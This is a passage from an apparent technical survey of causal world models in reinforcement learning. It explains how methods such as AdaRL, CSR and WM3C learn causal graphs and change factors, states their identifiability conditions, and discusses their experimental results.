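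The second approach, a sparsity penalty, needs no separate tests. Huang and colleagues train the masks together with the rest of the model, minimising the prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the number of arrows. An input stays in an equation only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. This method is easy to add to neural network training and also works while the variables are still being learned. But the result depends on the penalty's weight, and the penalty favours graphs with fewer arrows, whether or not those arrows are causal.

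The two approaches can give different results when variables always change together. Suppose that in all recordings the driver either brakes with the wiper on (a = −1, w = 1) or coasts with it off (a = 0, w = 0). Then v′ = v + a and v′ = v − w fit equally well and have the same number of arrows. Some methods penalise the size of the weights instead of the number of arrows, so their choice can depend on the units. If the sensor records an active wiper as 2 instead of 1, the wrong equation becomes v′ = v − ½w, which is penalised less than the correct one because its weight is smaller. A conditional independence test finds no evidence for either arrow, because the pedal never varies when the wiper is held fixed, and vice versa. The resulting model therefore leaves out the pedal.

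The driver can refute v′ = v − w with an intervention, by turning on the wiper once without braking and seeing that the car keeps its speed. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, trained an agent to look for such experiments itself. Their agent is in a grid world where it has to eat food to stay healthy and can collect keys that open chests. In two of the three versions of this world, it usually picks up a key before it reaches the food. The food signal is also unreliable, so food and key together predict health better than food alone, and the learned graph contains a false arrow from keys to health. To discover the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

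Their method works in a loop:

1. The agent acts at random, and a linear model with a sparsity penalty learns to predict each variable from the previous step. Large weights become arrows, an approach known as Granger causality.
2. An algorithm turns this graph into a new reward that pays the agent for proving the graph wrong.
3. PPO trains a policy on the new reward.
4. The model learns from the old and new data together, and the loop returns to step 2.

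Volodin and colleagues compared three rewards. The first targets a doubtful arrow, one whose weight varies when the model trains on different parts of the data. If, in the model, X raises Y, the reward is X − Y, which is largest when X is high and Y is low. The second rewards the agent for setting one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before. The third rewards the agent for the model's prediction error.

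In the version with randomly placed objects, a random policy was enough to find the correct graph. In the other two versions, a random policy and one trained on the game's own reward found it only very rarely, while the interventions found it more often. On the fixed map, the prediction-error reward worked best because it did not require choosing which arrow or variable to test. The other two rewards led to fast learning once the correct arrow or variable was chosen, but they stopped producing useful policies as the problems grew more complex.

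More random data would not necessarily have helped. In a simplified problem that Volodin and colleagues analyse, two signals predict the reward. With invented numbers, suppose signal A is wrong 5% of the time everywhere, while signal B is always right except in a remote place that the agent reaches only by making ten correct choices in a row. A random policy gets there about once in a thousand runs, so B looks far more reliable, and it still does after a million runs. An agent that goes to the remote place on purpose finds that B fails there every time. For this reason, Volodin and colleagues define the correct graph as the one with the smallest error under the policy that is worst for it:

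G* = argmin_G max_π L_π(G)

where L_π(G) is the prediction error of graph G on data from policy π.

Later methods also combine graph learning with exploration. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2026) describes one called ECL, which uses its current graph to look for data about what the agent can control, then updates the graph with that data. Offline agents cannot explore, so they depend entirely on recorded data.

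### When recordings determine the graph

Huang and colleagues prove that unlimited recordings determine all the masks if the agent observes the state variables and the standard Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold. In the proof, they pool the data from all tasks and add the task number as an extra variable.

1. Two variables have no arrow between them exactly when they are independent given the task number and some set of the other variables.
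2. Time order gives each arrow its direction.
3. If a variable still depends on the task number whatever else one holds fixed, then the mechanism that produces it differs between tasks.

The third step finds which mechanisms change between tasks without observing what causes the change. For example, if the tasks are cars with different brakes, the next speed still depends on the task number when the current speed and pedal position are fixed, but the next position does not when the current position and speed are fixed. This step also assumes that a changed mechanism remains detectable whichever variables one holds fixed. Without this assumption, the method may miss some of the changes.

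The Markov condition requires every independence that the graph implies to hold in the data. Since the car's graph has no arrow from the wiper to the next speed, the two must be independent given the current speed and the pedal. This fails if the recordings lack a common cause, such as rain, which affects the wiper and also makes the road slippery. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no common cause is missing.

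When variables are missing, there may be no single correct graph. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which an agent's first action leads to one of two states that look identical but have different successors. If the agent chooses the action leading to one of these states with probability p, the best prediction from the shared observation is that state's successor with probability p and the other successor with probability 1 − p. A model fitted to one policy's data is therefore wrong for a policy with a different p.

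Faithfulness is the reverse requirement: the data must contain no independences except those that the graph implies. It fails when two effects cancel out. By chance, this hardly ever happens exactly, but a controller can bring it about on purpose. Suppose cruise control chooses the pedal so that a = target − v. The next speed is then

v′ = v + (target − v) + disturbance = target + disturbance

In the recordings, the next speed is statistically independent of the current speed and the pedal, although both affect it. The better a policy controls a variable, the harder it is to learn from its recordings how the control works.

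Adding random actions helps with this. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied recordings of two to four agents in three coordination tasks. A learner might conclude from such recordings that a car sets off because its neighbour does, when both are responding to a green light. Ghosh replaced a share σ of the expert's behaviour with random actions:

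P(a | s) = (1 − σ) · expert policy + σ · random policy

The learned graph contained fewer errors when the actions were more random. With σ = 0, the experts' hidden intentions completely determined their actions, so the effects of the actions could not be separated in the recordings from everything else that went with those intentions. Randomisation also reduced the error in predicting how well other policies would perform, by up to a factor of about 100 for adversarial policies. However, it requires letting the experts make random moves, which may be unacceptable in traffic or a hospital.

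### What spurious inputs cost

Zhu and colleagues also calculate how much harm superfluous inputs can do to a world model. In the recordings where the car brakes exactly when the wiper is on, w = −a, so every equation of the form

v′ = v + (1 − λ)a − λw

fits perfectly, whatever the value of λ. A common way to choose among such equations is to prefer small squared weights. This gives λ = ½, which divides the effect equally between the pedal and the wiper. When the driver then brakes on a dry day (a = −1, w = 0), the model predicts only half of the actual loss of speed.

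Their main theorem carries such errors over to the value of a policy. With n_s state variables and n_a action variables, a model with one equation per state variable has n_s(n_s + n_a) possible inputs. The spurious density R is the share of these that the model uses although they have no causal effect. For linear models, the error in the value of a policy π is at most

|V_model − V_true| ≤ A√ε_π + B[n_s ε_c + (1 + κ) λ n_s(n_s + n_a) R]

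Here ε_π measures how far π departs from the behaviour policy, and ε_c is the largest random disturbance. κ and λ represent the strength of the spurious relations, where κ is their largest slope and λ is the largest weight that the model moves from a real cause to a spurious input. A and B depend on the discount factor γ and on the largest possible rewards and state values.

The car has 3 state variables and 1 action, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 possible inputs. If the model uses three spurious inputs, R = 3/12 = 0.25. A model without masks uses all seven spurious inputs, so R = 7/12 ≈ 0.58, and the correct graph has R = 0. The formula multiplies R by 12 again, so each spurious input adds (1 + κ)λ. With κ = 1 and λ = ½, three of them add 3 to the bracket.

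The bound shows what the error can depend on, but not how large it is. With γ = 0.9 and rewards and state values of at most 1, B is 45, so the three spurious inputs add 135 to the bound, even though no policy can earn a return above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The fact that the bound rises with R also does not prove that the actual error rises. The theorem assumes that the true graph is known, and Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of mistakes in a learned graph to future work.

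The experiments compare FOCUS with plain MOPO, which uses the same policy-learning algorithm without masks. The figures are average returns in the driving simulator and in a pendulum-balancing task.

| Source of the recordings | Driving: FOCUS, MOPO | Pendulum: FOCUS, MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| random policy | 68.1, −30.3 | 23.5, 8.5 |
| fixed, half-trained policy | −58.9, −50.1 | 24.9, 2.5 |
| all data from training that policy | 86.2, 46.2 | 49.2, 43.4 |

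The masks helped in five of the six cases, although results varied widely between runs. On the pendulum, they helped least with the most varied data, which is expected if variety weakens spurious correlations. In the driving simulator, both methods failed on data from the fixed policy. When a car drives at constant speed, its sideways velocity nearly determines its forward velocity, which makes it hard to learn which of the two changes the position. Zhu and colleagues reported results for only one of the standard robot tasks, the pendulum, and said they left out the others because of the frequency of the robots' observations.

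Ghosh's results raise the question of whether the graph itself improves predictions. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted more accurately. But the randomness of the actions was a common cause of both:

quality of the graph ← randomness of the actions → accuracy

Among models trained with the same σ, the connection disappeared, and a model without a graph did as well as a masked one trained on the same data. Masks helped when agents saw only part of the state and when the layout was new. A corrupted mask was worse than none. In these tasks, varied data therefore mattered more than the graph, except where the model had to generalise beyond its training data.

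### What a shared graph guarantees

Mutti and colleagues ask what an agent can achieve in a new environment without collecting any data there. They consider an infinite set of environments with the same variables but different dynamics. Each environment has its own causal graph, and the shared graph G contains only the arrows that occur in all of these graphs. Huang and colleagues instead keep an arrow if it occurs in any task.

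The transition probabilities of environment i are a product of a shared part and a specific part:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) = P_G(s′ | s, a) × Fᵢ(s′ | s, a)

The agent experiments in a limited number of training environments, finds G, and estimates P_G from all the data together. Given a new environment and its reward function, it plans as if P_G were the true dynamics. This works under four assumptions:

- Each variable has at most Z direct causes in G.
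- P_G is close to the true dynamics of every environment. Summed over all next states, the probabilities differ by at most λ.
- The training environments are diverse enough that any arrow they all share is shared by every environment. If all of them are windy and the new one is indoors, this fails.
- The specific parts average out over the training environments.

To illustrate the second assumption, suppose that under the shared model a robot has a 90% chance of reaching the next square and a 10% chance of slipping. If the true chances in some environment are 80% and 20%, the total difference is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so λ must be at least 0.2.

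Under these assumptions, the loss compared with the best possible policy is, with high probability, at most

V* − V^π ≤ ε_λ + ε

More training data can make ε as small as desired. The other term, ε_λ, comes from the difference between the shared model and the new environment, and only data from the new environment can reduce it. The assumption about λ must also hold in that environment. For an out-of-range environment with very different dynamics, λ may have to be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

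The bound on the training data needed grows polynomially with most quantities but exponentially with Z. If every variable has n possible values, the bound contains the factor n^(5Z+3). With ten values, allowing one more direct cause per variable raises the bound by a factor of at least 100,000. The result therefore depends on sparse graphs, and even for those the bound is far from a practical estimate. The agent must also be able to set the state before each training transition, which is easy in a simulator but seldom possible on a real machine.

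### When the agent sees only images

So far, the agent has known what the variables are. With images, an unknown process turns the state into pixels, and the agent has to invert it. Accurate predictions are no proof that it has found the real variables. Suppose a scene contains a ball at position p and a lamp of brightness b, both independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A network could represent the scene by

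z₁ = (p + b)/√2 and z₂ = (p − b)/√2

The variables z₁ and z₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they determine p and b exactly, so a decoder can reproduce every image from them. But pushing the ball changes both z₁ and z₂, and so does turning up the lamp. A change in one mechanism therefore looks like a change in both variables, and the graph over z₁ and z₂ contains arrows that match no causal relation in the world.

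Extra assumptions are needed to exclude such mixtures. It helps to assume, for example, that the variables depend on their own past, that each mechanism has few inputs, or that the data contain interventions. Even then, a method need not recover the variables exactly. Kori and Russo give the example of a robot with a red and a blue block. A model that stores the blocks in swapped places makes the same predictions and decisions, as long as it also swaps the targets of its actions. They therefore ask for recovery only up to differences that do not matter for the purpose at hand. For a causal graph, a suitable standard is component-wise identifiability, which allows the variables to be reordered and individually rescaled but not mixed. Under this standard, (b³, 2p) is an acceptable replacement for (p, b), but (z₁, z₂) is not.

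Huang and colleagues' theorem does not extend to images, since it assumes observed states. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, prove a result for hidden ones, as a foundation for an adaptation method called CSR. Their first theorem has three main conditions:

1. The process that turns the state into the image and reward must be invertible, so that image and reward together reveal the state.
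2. The learned variables must be independent of each other given the previous learned state.
3. The past must influence the variables in sufficiently varied ways. Let ζₖ be the logarithm of the probability density of variable k given the previous state. For each k, one vector collects the derivatives ∂²ζₖ/∂sₖ∂sₗ⁻ over all previous variables sₗ⁻, and a second collects ∂³ζₖ/∂sₖ²∂sₗ⁻. All these vectors, for all k, must be linearly independent as functions.

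If a model meets the second condition and reproduces the distribution of the data, each of its variables corresponds to exactly one real variable. If the Markov condition and faithfulness also hold, the masks are identifiable too. In the proof, the independence in the second condition forces certain mixed derivatives to be zero. Under the third condition, this is possible only if no learned variable mixes several real ones.

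The conditions exclude some common situations. A single image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, so the first condition fails unless the observation contains several frames. The third condition fails whenever a variable has normally distributed noise of constant variance σ². Then ζₖ is −(sₖ − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where m depends on the previous state. Its second derivative with respect to sₖ is −1/σ², which does not depend on the past, so the second vector is zero. The theorem also does not cover fully deterministic dynamics, which have no such density.

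Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, obtain a guarantee for the very case of normal noise, but a weaker one. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar representations to related images, such as two frames of a video, while keeping the distribution of all representations standard normal. Without the second requirement, it could simply map every image to the same point. Klindt and colleagues assume that the real variables are independent and standard normal and change according to

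z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two frames. They prove that the best representation is then a rotation or reflection of the real variables, with no nonlinear distortion. The reason is that distortions are harder to predict. A linear feature has correlation ρ between frames, a purely quadratic one only ρ². With ρ = 0.9, a feature that is half linear and half quadratic in variance reaches 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855, so the encoder does better with the linear one.

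A rotation preserves distances, so an agent can plan a short path to a goal in the learned representation. But recovering the variables only up to rotation and reflection is not enough to learn a causal graph, because (z₁, z₂) is itself a rotation and reflection of (p, b). Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only those with normally distributed variables have the linear guarantee.

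How the data is collected therefore matters. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. In one condition, they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, with pairs of related poses that followed the equation above. In the other, they took the images from 10,000 episodes of a trained agent. They then measured R², the share of variance that a linear prediction explains.

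| Training images | Predicting the representation from the joint angles | Predicting each joint angle from the representation |
|---|---|---|
| normally distributed poses, ρ = 0.9 or higher | 0.95 | 0.95 for both together |
| trained agent, frames 8 steps apart | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.78 |
| trained agent, consecutive frames | −0.39 | 0.71 and −0.03 |

The best value for any spacing of the agent's frames was 0.50. A negative value means the prediction is worse than using the average. At a spacing of 8, the representation still contained much of the information about the joints, but in a distorted form. Planning in that representation also led to longer paths, while planning with the encoder trained on normally distributed poses did about as well as planning with the true angles.

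Unlike in the normal poses, the angles in the agent's data were not normally distributed, the two joints moved at different speeds, and angles could wrap around at the joint limits. The experiment does not show which of these differences caused the worse result. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, which is very different from recordings of a policy that heads straight for its goal.

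## Adapting by re-estimating only what changed

An agent that has learned which variables affect which must still handle differences between tasks. It can ignore them and rely only on what all tasks share, or it can represent them with a small change factor θ and re-estimate θ in each new task.

### Relying on what all tasks share

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) takes the first approach. In a block MDP, the hidden state has the same dynamics and rewards in every task, and only the observations it produces differ. For example, a dishwashing robot has the same job even if the kitchen's wallpaper changes. Each observation must also correspond to exactly one hidden state.

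Their method builds on invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016. It searches for a set of variables that lets a single predictor work equally well in all training tasks. In the door problem, it would keep the door and drop the light, provided the light's behaviour varied across the training tasks.

An agent that plans ahead needs to know more than the direct causes of the reward. In Cartpole, a standard problem in which a cart has to balance a pole, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But the velocities of the cart and pole determine where they will be next, so the agent needs them to predict its return. Zhang and colleagues prove that the direct causes of the reward, together with all their causal ancestors, form a valid summary of the state in every task of the family, including unseen ones. *Generalization Through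 the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) restates the result and contrasts it with ordinary regression, where the direct causes of the target suffice.

The theorem assumes that variables do not affect each other within a time step and that each task differs from the others by an intervention on a single observed variable. One training task may not be enough to find the smallest valid set. The guarantee also weakens as the states the agent visits in a new task get further from those it visited in training, because the bound on the model's prediction error grows with that distance.

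If only the observations change, as when someone moves a camera or dims the lights, nothing more is needed, because the best action in each hidden state stays the same. This no longer holds when the dynamics change. In the earlier example of the robot on a line, now without disturbances, suppose the robot is at position 0 and its target is at 1. On ground with friction μ = 0.2, the right push is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and with μ = 0.5 it is 1/0.5 = 2. A policy that takes μ as an input reaches the target on both kinds of ground, but a policy that ignores friction has to use the same push on both. If the two kinds are equally common, the best compromise is 1.25, which leaves the robot 0.375 short of the target on the rougher ground.

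Huang and colleagues also object that the more tasks an agent trains on, the less those tasks may all have in common. If the robot's tasks differ only in friction, they still share the reward equation. If tasks with other targets are added, neither equation is the same across all of them. More varied experience then gives an invariant method less shared structure to use, although it ought to help.

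### Describing the difference between tasks

AdaRL, the method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the parts that differ and gives them their own inputs. Besides the masked equations for the state variables, whose change factor is written θˢ from here on, its model has one for the image o and one for the reward r. Leaving out the masks,

o = g(s, θᵒ, noise)

r = h(s, a, θʳ, noise)

All tasks share the same functions and masks and differ only in the change factors θˢ, θᵒ and θʳ, which stay constant within a task. For the robot, θˢ would be the friction, θʳ the position of the target and θᵒ perhaps the brightness of the camera image.

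A policy seldom needs all of this. Huang and colleagues define the smallest sufficient set recursively:

1. Include every state variable with an arrow to the reward.
2. Include every state variable with an arrow to a variable already in the set, and repeat until no more qualify.
3. Include every change factor with an arrow to the reward or to a state variable in the set.

The first two steps collect the causal ancestors of the reward, as in a block MDP. The third step adds what the agent must know about the task.

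As an invented example, take the car with position p, speed v and wiper w, and add a fourth variable, the wetness m of the road. The wiper is now automatic, and a is the pedal:

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + θ₁(1 − m)a

m′ = m

w′ = θ₂m

r = −|p − θ₃|

Here θ₁ is the strength of the engine and brakes, θ₂ the speed of the wiper motor and θ₃ the destination. A fourth factor, θ₄, sets the brightness of the camera image. Position enters the set first because the reward depends on it. Speed follows because it affects the next position, and then wetness, because it affects the next speed. The wiper affects none of these, so it stays out. Of the change factors, θ₃ affects the reward and θ₁ affects the speed, so the policy takes the form

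π(a | p, v, m, θ₁, θ₃)

A car with a different wiper motor or camera can therefore keep its policy. The model still has to estimate θ₄, since it might otherwise classify a darker image as a wet road.

Huang and colleagues prove that this set is sufficient and minimal under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions. It is minimal for predicting the return, but choosing the best action can require less. For example, if the reward included a bonus equal to w, the wiper and its motor would enter the set, even though the driver can't influence either and should drive exactly as before.

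### Training AdaRL and moving it to a new task

AdaRL does nearly all of its learning before the new task arrives:

1. A random policy collects data in each training task. For Cartpole, this means 10,000 trials of 40 steps per task.
2. A neural network learns the model from all tasks together. Its encoder infers the hidden state from the images, rewards and actions so far, and its decoder reconstructs the current image and reward and predicts the next ones. Each task has its own θ, which training adjusts like any other parameter. Penalties keep the number of arrows small and the values of θ similar across tasks.
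3. The masks determine the smallest sufficient set.
4. Double DQN, a variant of DQN, trains one policy on all the training tasks, with the variables and change factors of that set as inputs.
5. In the new task, the agent records a few samples and fits θ to them. All other parameters stay fixed, including those of the policy.

The last step needs little data because it only estimates a few numbers. If three pushes with a = 1 move the robot on a line by 0.52, 0.47 and 0.51, the average is 0.5, so the friction μ is about 0.5. A policy already trained to use μ can then choose the correct push, a = 2, without further training.

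Huang and colleagues also bound the error of the learned values on held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with no training error and unlimited data from each of n training tasks, the bound contains the term

√[(D + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails and D measures how far the learned distribution over θ departs from the one assumed at the start. D is usually smaller when θ has fewer entries, which is an argument for small change factors. The guarantee itself is weak. With the five training tasks of the Cartpole experiments, D = 0 and δ = 0.05, the term is already 0.81, and it takes about 500 tasks to bring it down to 0.1.

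### What AdaRL gains, and where

In the Cartpole experiments, the agent trained with gravity values from 5 to 40, or with cart masses from 0.5 to 4.5. Huang and colleagues then tested it on new values inside and outside these ranges. Each method received 50 samples from the test task, and the scores are averages over 30 random seeds. The agent observed the state variables directly. CAVIA is a meta-RL method that adapts only a small set of parameters. The last column gives scores for an agent trained entirely on the test task.

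| Test task | AdaRL | AdaRL without masks | PEARL | CAVIA | Trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravity 15 | 2217.6 | 1940.5 | 1647.4 | 1603.0 | 2486.1 |
| gravity 55 (out of range) | 508.3 | 439.5 | 434.5 | 392.0 | 693.9 |
| mass 1.0 | 2260.2 | 1946.2 | 1784.0 | 2139.7 | 2678.2 |
| mass 5.5 (out of range) | 1001.7 | 874.5 | 793.9 | 972.6 | 1405.6 |
| gravity and mass, in range | 1428.4 | 1157.4 | 1260.8 | 1012.5 | 1984.2 |
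| gravity and mass, out of range | 689.4 | 596.0 | 544.3 | 648.2 | 939.4 |

AdaRL had the highest average of the adaptive methods in every row, and the masks raised its score by 14 to 23%. At gravity 55, a separate θ without the masks gave almost no advantage over PEARL. At gravity 15, AdaRL reached 89% of the score of the agent trained on the test task, but at gravity 55 it reached only 73%, which is still a good result outside the training range. The learned θ for gravity was roughly a linear function of the true value, which may have helped AdaRL extrapolate to 55. The method does not guarantee this linear relationship, or that the policy will respond correctly to values of θ that did not occur in training.

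Several of AdaRL's gains are small or uncertain. Its leads over PEARL and CAVIA were not statistically significant at gravity 15 or mass 1.0, nor was its lead over its own version without masks at gravity 15. At mass 5.5, it beat CAVIA by only 3%. With 10,000 samples from the test task instead of 50, PEARL overtook it at mass 5.5, scoring 1294.5 to AdaRL's 1263.5. Knowing the structure therefore seems to help most when data are scarce.

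When the agent received images instead of the state variables, the masks helped most against image noise. At a noise level beyond the training range, they raised the score from 2018.9 to 3640.9. In Pong, AdaRL trained on images rotated by 0° and 180°. On images rotated by 270°, it scored 15.75 with the masks and 12.67 without them.

A change of colour in Pong leaves the best policy unchanged, so an invariant method should be able to cope with it. PSM, which gives similar representations to states that call for similar behaviour, handled a new colour inside the training range almost as well as AdaRL, scoring 19.02 against 19.14. A change of image size also leaves the best policy unchanged, but there PSM scored only 12.65 against AdaRL's 16.65, so a method won't necessarily find a shared policy just because one exists.

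The evidence is weakest for changes in the reward. Huang and colleagues made the reward in Pong depend on where the ball hits the paddle. With 50 samples, AdaRL had no significant advantage over any of the three other transfer methods in three of four tests, and in one of those three tests Meta-Q-learning, another meta-RL method, scored slightly higher. Huang and colleagues also chose the number of entries in θ to suit each kind of change in Pong, for example one for image size, two for rotation and three for colour. In a new application, the designer may not know how many are needed.

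### When the new task contains new variables

A change factor can adjust the equations of an existing model, but it can't represent something the model has no variable for. CoinRun, a platform game, has only a few stationary obstacles at its easy levels, while moving enemies attack the player at the harder ones. CSR, the adaptation method of Yang and colleagues, can therefore enlarge the model:

1. It fits θ to data from the new task, with everything else fixed, and measures the error in predicting the next image. If the error is below the model's final error on the first task, it keeps the old policy and uses it with the new θ.
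2. Otherwise it adds state variables. A search tries different numbers of them, with a score that rewards a lower prediction error and deducts 0.01 for each added variable. The model and policy then continue training from their previous parameters.
3. During this training, a sparsity penalty removes arrows. CSR ignores any variable that no longer affects the image, the reward or another state variable, but it can bring the variable back in a later task.

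CSR has a looser criterion than AdaRL for keeping a variable. It would keep the wiper in the car example because the wiper is visible in the image, even though it does not affect the reward.

Yang and colleagues tested CSR on a sequence of four Cartpole tasks with image inputs and a maximum score of 500. For a comparison without causal structure, they used Dreamer, the world model on which they built CSR.

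| Task | What is new | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | training from scratch | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| 2 | gravity and cart mass | 397.6 | 468.0 | 500.0 |
| 3 | friction, shown by the colour of the track | 311.6 | 410.0 | 500.0 |
| 4 | six possible forces instead of two | 356.3 | 407.5 | 500.0 |

CSR needed 50,000 steps of data for the first task but only 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 for the others. The third task is the clearest example of why a model may have to grow. Its friction changes every five steps, but θ is constant within a task by definition, so AdaRL has no suitable way to store the friction. The change chosen for this task is therefore one that AdaRL cannot represent, and the result confirms that CSR can represent it.

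The added variables do not necessarily correspond to single causes. CSR added four on average in Cartpole, although friction was the only new physical quantity. The added variables did contain relevant information, though. When Yang and colleagues switched them off in the Atari game Crazy Climber, the model still reconstructed most of the buildings but not the climber. In CoinRun, CSR always added variables for the harder levels, and it adapted better than the other methods.

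A broader test used five Atari games. In each game, the agent faced four tasks with randomly chosen modes and difficulty levels. The scores are averages over the four tasks and five runs.

| Game | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,010 ± 339 | 1,148 ± 126 | 1,587 ± 127 |
| Bank Heist | 1,314 ± 342 | 1,285 ± 132 | 1,454 ± 179 |
| Crazy Climber | 68,027 ± 15,629 | 62,565 ± 15,162 | 88,307 ± 18,030 |
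| Gopher | 5,607 ± 1,983 | 5,360 ± 1,736 | 6,719 ± 1,703 |
| Pong | 18.0 ± 3.1 | 17.6 ± 2.7 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |

CSR had the highest average in every game, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Alien. AdaRL scored below Dreamer in four of the five games, so a change factor and masks brought no visible benefit in those four without the option of adding variables. The averages also include the first task, which each method learned from scratch, so they mix ordinary learning with adaptation. In a separate comparison, CSR's rewards in the Atari games rose faster and higher with the masks than without them. This is better evidence that the structure helps, because both versions could add variables.

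Searching for the number of variables to add takes a lot of computation because CSR has to train a model of each size it tries. Yang and colleagues found that it still worked better than adding a random number of variables, or adding a fixed number and pruning the surplus.

### When θ and the added variables are identifiable

A low prediction error does not prove that θ has captured the real difference between tasks. Yang and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which takes the state variables as already identified and assumes that they follow

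s′ = As + Ba + Cθˢ + noise

The theorem requires an invertible matrix A, linearly independent columns in C, and a known starting state. Under these conditions, θ is component-wise identifiable, meaning that each learned entry corresponds to one real factor.

The assumed equation is restrictive because a change factor must shift the next state by the same amount whatever the agent does, as a steady wind might. The theorem therefore doesn't cover friction in the robot example, which multiplies the push, or gravity in Cartpole, whose effect depends on the angle of the pole.

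The proof also doesn't establish the full theorem. It shows that the true θ can be computed from the learned one and vice versa, but the learned entries could still be mixtures of the true ones. For example, a model that replaces (θ₁, θ₂) with (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁ − θ₂) and adjusts C to match produces exactly the same data. A sparsity penalty can rule out such mixtures when the factors affect different variables, because mixing then adds arrows, but it may not when both factors affect the same variables.

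For nonlinear dynamics, the evidence is only experimental. Yang and colleagues ran simulations in which the learned θ rose or fell steadily with the true value, as it had for AdaRL. They used normally distributed noise of constant variance, for which their theorem on the state variables does not hold. A useful θ can therefore be learned even when the theory's conditions are not met, although a steady relationship with one factor does not show that several factors would stay separate.

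A third theorem establishes that added variables are identifiable if they are a differentiable function of the current image and reward and if they meet the conditions for the original state variables. The friction in the Cartpole experiment can meet the first requirement because the colour of the track reveals it. If the track always looked the same, one image and reward would generally not be enough to determine the friction.

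### Tying components to words

AdaRL and CSR can use only the data to infer how tasks differ, but a description of the task is often available too. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Huang, 2025) uses the words in this description to divide the hidden state into parts. An agent that has learned to open a drawer and to close a window should then be able to open a window with little further practice.

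Their model, WM3C, has one component of the state for each kind of word, such as a verb and an object. The next value of component cᵢ depends on its own word lᵢ, the previous state and the action:

cᵢ′ ~ P(cᵢ′ | lᵢ, s, a)

The verb can still influence the object over time, because each component depends on the whole previous state. During training, one term of the objective strengthens the statistical link between a word and its own component, and another weakens the word's links with the other components. Masks select the variables needed to reconstruct the image and predict the reward, and the policy receives only those relevant to the reward.

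Wang and Huang prove block-wise identifiability, meaning the model may mix variables within a component but not across components. The result requires that the relation between the state and the agent's observations is invertible, and that the variables are independent of each other given the words, the previous state and the action. A component with n variables also needs at least n + 1 words that affect it in sufficiently different ways. For example, to identify an object component with two variables, the agent must train with at least three objects.

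A synthetic test nearly met these conditions. It had three kinds of word with three values each, and two state variables per component. WM3C trained on 24 of the 27 combinations. On these known combinations, each learned component predicted its true counterpart with R² above 0.9 and the other components with R² of about 0.1. On the three unseen combinations, WM3C predicted the hidden state without receiving further observations, and did so more accurately than the other world models and causal methods it was compared with.

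The larger experiment used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. WM3C trained on 18 tasks for 5 million steps in total and then had 250,000 steps to adapt to each of nine new ones. Seven of these were recombined tasks, such as opening a window or pushing a mug. For these seven, Wang and Huang retrained the policy and the parts of the model that govern the dynamics, but left the image encoder and decoder fixed. This adaptation uses far more data and changes far more parameters than AdaRL's, which fits a few numbers to 50 samples and doesn't change the policy.

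Averaged over three random seeds, WM3C's success rates on the seven recombined tasks were higher than those of DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, even though DreamerV3 could adjust all its parameters. The division into components may not account for all of this advantage, because WM3C had already done better on the training tasks and its dynamics model received the words as input. When Wang and Huang removed the masks and the terms that tie words to components, WM3C learned more slowly, and the slowdown was greater with 18 tasks than with five. They measured this only on training tasks, not on new combinations.

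The theorem does not explain the Meta-World results either. The training tasks contain ten verbs, enough to identify a verb component with at most nine variables, but each component of the trained model has more than 500 entries. Still, the components behaved roughly as intended. Altering the object component changed the objects in the reconstructed image but not the robot arm. Altering the verb component made the gripper disappear but left the objects intact.

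The other two test tasks each included something unfamiliar. One involved a coffee machine's button, and the other required pressing a handle from the side. Results on these tasks were mixed, and retraining only the dynamics and policy was not always enough.

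## Separating the task from the policy that collected the data

AdaRL collected its training data with the same random policy in every task, so the actions did not reveal which task a recording came from. In offline meta-RL, each task usually has its own behaviour policy, trained on that task alone. The actions then reveal the task, and a context encoder can learn to recognise the policy while ignoring the rewards and transitions that define the task.

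### A shortcut through the actions

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a line. Each push moves it one step to the left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and its reward is r = −|x′ − g|. The goal g is at −3 in one task and at 3 in the other. An expert at each task records three pushes:

| Task | Pushes | Positions reached | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal left | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −2, −3 | −2, −1, 0 |
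| goal right | +1, +1, +1 | 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0 |

An encoder that outputs the average push gives z = −1 for the first task and z = 1 for the second. These values separate the training tasks perfectly, and a policy that receives z solves both.

In a new episode the agent does not know where the goal is, so it begins with random pushes. Suppose the goal is on the right and the pushes are left, left, right. Their average is −⅓, which is closer to −1 than to 1, so the policy heads left. Half the time, at least two of the three random pushes point away from the goal, so this encoder does no better than chance. Yet the first push alone was enough to locate the goal, because moving to −1 earned −4 and would have earned −2 if the goal were on the left.

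In the recordings, the causal graph is

actions ← behaviour policy ← task → rewards

Random exploration is an intervention on the actions, so they no longer carry information about the task.

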